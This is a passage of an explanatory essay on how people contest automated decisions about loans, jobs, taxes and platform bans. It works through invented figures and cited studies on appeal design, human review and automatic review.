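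Seeing her record could change her mind. Suppose 60% of wrong refusals involve a mistake that the applicant would recognise in her record, while 2% of correct refusals involve a mistake that made no difference. If she finds a mistake, the chance that her refusal was wrong is

(0.08 × 0.6) ÷ (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.02) = 72%

If she finds no mistake in the record, the chance that her refusal was wrong is about 3%. She would contest the refusal if she found a mistake and accept it if she didn't. The record therefore raises the perceived chance of error mainly for people whose refusals were wrong, which a general reminder about bias can't do. But with these invented figures, 320 of the 800 wrongly refused people would find no mistake and might feel reassured.

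### Two notices for one refusal

An imaginary bank could announce the same refusal in very different ways. It could claim to be objective:

> We have declined your application for a £5,000 loan. Our automated system assessed it objectively and without human bias, using the same criteria we apply to every customer.

Or it could give the borrower something to check:

> We have declined your application for a £5,000 loan. A computer program made this decision using the information below. Please check that this information is correct.
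>
> - Yearly income: £24,000
> - Monthly debt repayments: £610
> - Missed payments in the past two years: 1
>
> We would have approved the loan if your yearly income had been at least £27,000 and everything else had stayed the same.
>
> Our program makes mistakes. We recently rechecked 400 refusals chosen at random and found that 32 (8%) were wrong under our lending rules.

A woman who earns £34,000 can see from the longer notice that the bank has the wrong salary and that the mistake cost her the loan. Neither the record nor the statement about income would have shown her both. The evidence for the separate elements is uneven:

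| Element | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on spotting wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of objectivity | A similar claim about fairness made no detectable difference when little was at stake | No direct test |
| "The same criteria" for everyone | No direct test, but an equally empty line about regulations raised it | No direct test |
| Data used | No direct test | Good arguments, but no experiment with refused people |
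| What would have changed the result | Raised it, especially for automated decisions | No direct test on refusals; likely to miss many data errors |
| Error rate for refusals | No direct test | Figures for individual predictions helped people who used AI advice, but an average rate is less specific |

The longer notice is reasonable to try, but the elements that seem most useful for finding errors have the least direct evidence. The bank could test them by sending different notices to randomly chosen applicants and having independent reviewers recheck the refusals, to see whether people contested more of the wrong refusals or simply more refusals, right or wrong. The bank would need about 290 wrong refusals for each notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong refusals that people contest. If 8% of refusals are wrong, reviewers would have to recheck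 about 3,600 refusals per notice.

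## How to build an appeal route that people use

When a loan applicant tells a bank that it recorded her £34,000 salary as £24,000, someone has to read her objection, accept a payslip as evidence and have the authority to change the lending decision, preferably before she borrows elsewhere at a worse rate.

A bank that sets up an appeal route may want customers to think its decisions are fair, want more of them to appeal, or want to correct more of its mistakes. It can achieve one of these goals without the others. Progress on mistakes depends on two numbers:

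share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wrong decisions that people contest × share of those that reviewers correct

A new appeal route can improve customers' opinion of the bank without raising either number on the right.

### Fairer before anyone appeals

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. In one version, the bank allowed no appeal. In another, Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would reconsider. In a third, Kim could ask a new person to decide afresh from the information already on file. Both kinds of appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

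Kim hadn't appealed in any version of the story, so participants thought better of the process simply because an appeal was available. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because one of the seven items in the fairness measure covered whether the bank could correct its decision, and that item improved most. Participants still thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of Kim's chance to express a view averaged −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send more information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below zero.

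An appeal route that makes decisions seem fairer could also make people less inclined to appeal. In *Paying Your Fair Share*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner ran a field experiment on American property taxes, which owners can appeal. They changed households' beliefs about the average tax rate others pay. Believing that others paid a higher rate made the tax seem fairer and made households less likely to appeal. This is rare evidence linking perceived fairness to real appeals, although it isn't about machines. The information may also have directly lowered E, the perceived chance of error, because an owner who learns that others pay a high rate has less reason to think her own bill is a mistake.

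A bank could therefore add an appeal button and get higher fairness ratings without receiving more appeals. The ratings would probably rise even if nobody at the bank read the appeals.

### Why job seekers want an appeal

People also like having the option to appeal when they choose where to apply. Wang and colleagues' hiring study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In it, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and also differed in who made the decision and what else they offered.

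| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part, instead of AI deciding alone | 27.2 |
| Appeal: a human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out: applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

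Participants had to pick one of two systems, so the average system had a 50% chance of being chosen. The 15.6-point effect means that they chose systems with an appeal about 58% of the time and systems without one about 42% of the time.

If people want appeals in order to reverse mistakes, they should value an appeal more when mistakes are common. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one at a 30% error rate as at 10%. If the value of an appeal rose in proportion and still averaged 15.6 points, it would go from about 8 points at the lowest error rate to about 23 at the highest. Wang and colleagues found no reliable change in an appeal's value, and their 90% interval rules out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The opt-out and the audit didn't become reliably more valuable either. Human involvement was, if anything, worth slightly less at the highest error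 rate.

One explanation is that people want an appeal because it shows that the employer considers them worth listening to, however often its software is wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other possibilities. Applicants may doubt that appeals work at a firm that makes so many mistakes, in which case R, the perceived chance that a review would correct an error, falls as E rises. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

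If standing is the main reason, people may not appeal more often where errors are more common. One rejected applicant might appeal because the email was curt, while another might leave a real mistake alone because knowing she could appeal was enough for her. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants chose between imaginary systems and never decided whether to appeal. The appeals in the descriptions also cost nothing, and participants weren't told how well those appeals worked.

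An employer that followed these preferences wouldn't necessarily find the most errors. Job seekers valued the bias audit least, although audits can reveal problems that no applicant would notice. They also slightly preferred having AI make suggestions to a human over having AI screen applicants first and a human choose among those who pass. This preference was no stronger when the AI wrongly rejected more people, even though only the first system lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject.

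### Who should review the decision

According to Pursuit, many respondents to the Australian government's consultation on AI ethics asked who could contest a decision, what they could contest and how a review should work. Researchers have since asked people subject to AI decisions what they would prefer.

In *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study about loans, Lyons and three colleagues had people choose between reviews that differed in who carried them out, how they worked and how long they took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Wang and colleagues report that these borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. A bank that hires human reviewers but never lets customers speak to them may therefore be offering what customers value less.

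People may also want a human reviewer for reasons that have little to do with correcting errors. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. They argue that human reviewers seem easier to influence.

Offering a human reviewer should therefore raise R and bring in more appeals. Some will come from people who know the decision was right but hope to persuade the reviewer anyway. The reviewer may also defer to the program, as many of the Greek teachers seemed to, and then the extra appeals would correct few errors.

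Adding a human to the original decision doesn't clearly make up for the lack of an appeal. In the experiment about Kim's loan, some participants read that a bank employee checked any decision the program had low confidence in. This made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In exploratory analyses, participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when the employee was involved.

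A later experiment was more favourable to human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 223 people read about a city that was looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human and an AI deciding together were more able and better-intentioned than an AI alone. Perceived ability and integrity, but not perceived good intentions, statistically explained the effect of human involvement on perceived fairness. Kim's bank used its employee only for uncertain cases, so participants in that experiment may have assumed that no human had looked at Kim's application. That could explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in setting and in how they measured fairness.

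The reviewer's independence also matters. Homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, can appeal an official valuation to the Assessor's Office, which produced it, and then to a separate Board of Review, or they can go straight to the board. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of the county's valuation algorithm, reports that about 4% of properties with no appeal to the Assessor receive a reduction from the board each year.

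### What people can challenge

Before the main loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weight, and ten mentioned the use of AI. An ordinary appeal often can't address either complaint, because the reviewer has to apply the bank's existing rules.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees imagined being flagged by a program that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals but never put into use. They wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision, and to know who was responsible for what. They also hoped for support from the city and from other people in the same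 position. Even a short online form meets few of these needs if people fill it in alone.

People may bring wider grievances to an appeal even when the reviewer can't address them. In *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go?*, Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment that changed households' beliefs about the share of their property tax that went to public schools. This changed how likely the households were to file an appeal, although school spending is irrelevant to whether an official has overvalued a house. A rise in appeals can therefore reflect anger about a policy as well as mistakes in individual cases.

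An organisation could provide a separate route for objections to its rules. If 40 rejected applicants complain that a hiring program penalises career breaks, the employer should examine how the program treats career breaks instead of answering each complaint separately. That would also help it find applicants who were affected but didn't complain.

The explanation that comes with a decision can affect which errors people find. In research by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, an explanation that focused on data helped participants challenge faulty logic in credit decisions, such as a program ignoring a relevant fact about the consumer. But it made them worse at noticing when the data were wrong. One reason the FCA suggests is that people had more information to check, so a mistake was harder to spot.

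That suggests the itemised loan notice may not work well, because it relied on the woman finding a wrong salary in her record. The bank might do better to list only a few important facts, or to ask about them one at a time. She would find it hard to answer "Is your yearly income £24,000?" without noticing the mistake. A prefilled form like this would also save her from working out what to write, but the bank would need to test it with people whose records contain errors.

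### What new evidence to allow

Participants rated the two appeals in Kim's story as about equally fair, but the appeals would correct different mistakes. Sending new information can correct the file but doesn't change the bank's model. If a new person decides from the same file, their judgment replaces the model's, but any errors in the data remain. The woman with the wrong salary would probably win by sending new information and lose with a new reviewer, who would also see £24,000. An applicant whom the model misjudged despite an accurate file would need the new reviewer.

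Suppose 60% of wrong refusals come from bad data and 40% from bad judgment. If accepting new information corrects 80% of the data errors only, and a fresh decision from the old file corrects 80% of the judgment errors only, then the first kind of appeal corrects 48% of the wrong refusals that people contest and the second corrects 32%. An appeal that allows both corrects 80%. A bank that relied on fairness ratings alone could easily pick the least effective design.

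*AppealMod* (2023) notes that most appeal systems on social media give users no space to explain themselves. When Vaccaro and colleagues provided that space in an experiment, users defended their behaviour, added context and questioned the platform's rules. But none of the appeal designs they tested made the process seem fairer. A text box may help a reviewer find mistakes without improving users' opinion of the platform.

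### How fast and at what cost

A review is worth little if it ends too late to help. If an employer fills a job within four weeks but takes six to review a rejection, V, the value of having an error corrected, is close to zero for an applicant who wanted that job. The employer can avoid this by answering sooner or keeping a place open. The government can stop collecting a disputed debt until the review ends, much as an American cardholder can withhold payment of a disputed charge.

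Speed and human attention can conflict. In comments on Kim's loan, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, while 47 said that a process without humans could be quick. Some of those 47 said that a quick refusal would let Kim look for money elsewhere.

Property taxes provide the best field evidence on C, the burden of contesting. In *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) combined a field experiment with a quasi-experiment, which uses differences the researchers did not create. They found that both the expected savings and the trouble of filing strongly influenced whether households contested their taxes. This supports giving V and C a central place in the inequality. In a 2020 version of the paper, they also discussed how cheap help for disadvantaged groups could reduce economic and racial gaps in who appeals.

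Cook County has such a gap. *Fairness Drift* reports that owners in neighbourhoods with larger minority populations are less likely to appeal and less likely to hire a professional to represent them. Those who do appeal get somewhat larger reductions. Perhaps they appeal only when the overvaluation is obvious, in which case some owners with smaller errors may not be appealing. The gap in appeals did little to reduce the fairness gains from the county's new algorithm, so unequal use of appeals doesn't always undo the benefits of a better system.

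Making appeals harder can also save reviewers' time without reducing the number of successful ones. *AppealMod* reports a four-month trial in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Users appealing a ban were randomly assigned to the usual process or to one that required more information before a volunteer moderator looked at the case. With the extra step, moderators saw only about 30% of the initial appeals but granted roughly as many as under the usual process.

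The step seems mainly to have removed appeals that would have failed. It also gave moderators facts they could use, which a fee or a longer queue wouldn't do. But the number of appeals moderators granted doesn't show how many bans were wrong. And giving up doesn't reliably show that a case is weak when the person is ill, doesn't read the language well or, like the Irula applicants near Chennai, can't afford to miss work. A benefits agency that copied the design could lose many of its strongest appeals.

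No published field trial seems to have randomly given people a shorter or prefilled appeal form after an automated decision about a loan, job or benefit. The tax experiments are the closest evidence on reducing the effort, while the Reddit trial tested increasing it. Neither measured the share of all wrong decisions that people managed to get corrected.

### Reviews that start without a request

An organisation can choose cases for review itself instead of relying on people to appeal. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the admissions process at Virginia Tech, where a human reader and an AI-supported system both score applicants' essays. If the scores disagree, another human reviews the essay. The applicant doesn't have to suspect a mistake, pay anything or know that the scores differed.

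How many errors such a check corrects depends on which cases it selects. In the invented system from earlier, appeals corrected 128 of the 800 wrong refusals. Suppose a second scorer selects 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals for automatic review. If these include half of the wrong ones, reviewers who correct 80% of the errors they see will fix 320. But if the second scorer was trained on the same flawed records as the first, it may repeat most of the same mistakes. If its selection were no better than chance, it would include 80 wrong refusals, and reviewers would fix only 64, half as many as appeals corrected.

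Automatic review can also leave people worse off. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, an American lender that randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed humans to review the algorithm's decisions. Reviewed borrowers got significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with identical visible credit profiles. The reviewers' changes to the rates helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted, so the reviewers had apparently found real risks that it missed. Appeals would be unlikely to reveal such errors, because a borrower with too low a rate has no reason to complain.

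If an appeal can make the result worse, fewer people will want one. Suppose a borrower thinks a review has a 30% chance of saving her £300 and a 30% chance of costing her £300. The expected gain is zero, so she has no financial reason to appeal even if it takes no effort. An organisation that wants people to appeal could promise that doing so won't leave them worse off, and could run its own checks to find mistakes that benefited them.

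Automatic review may do little for people's sense of being heard. An applicant who doesn't know that her case is being reviewed can't explain herself or send missing evidence, such as a payslip. Medicare Advantage combines appeals with automatic review. A patient or doctor can send new evidence with the first appeal, and if the plan refuses again, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

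No published field trial seems to have compared automatic review with review on request for automated refusals. LendingClub's random selection shows what human review changed, but not whether borrowers would have asked for it. A trial could randomly assign refusals to either route and have independent experts recheck a sample from both, including refusals that had not been reviewed.
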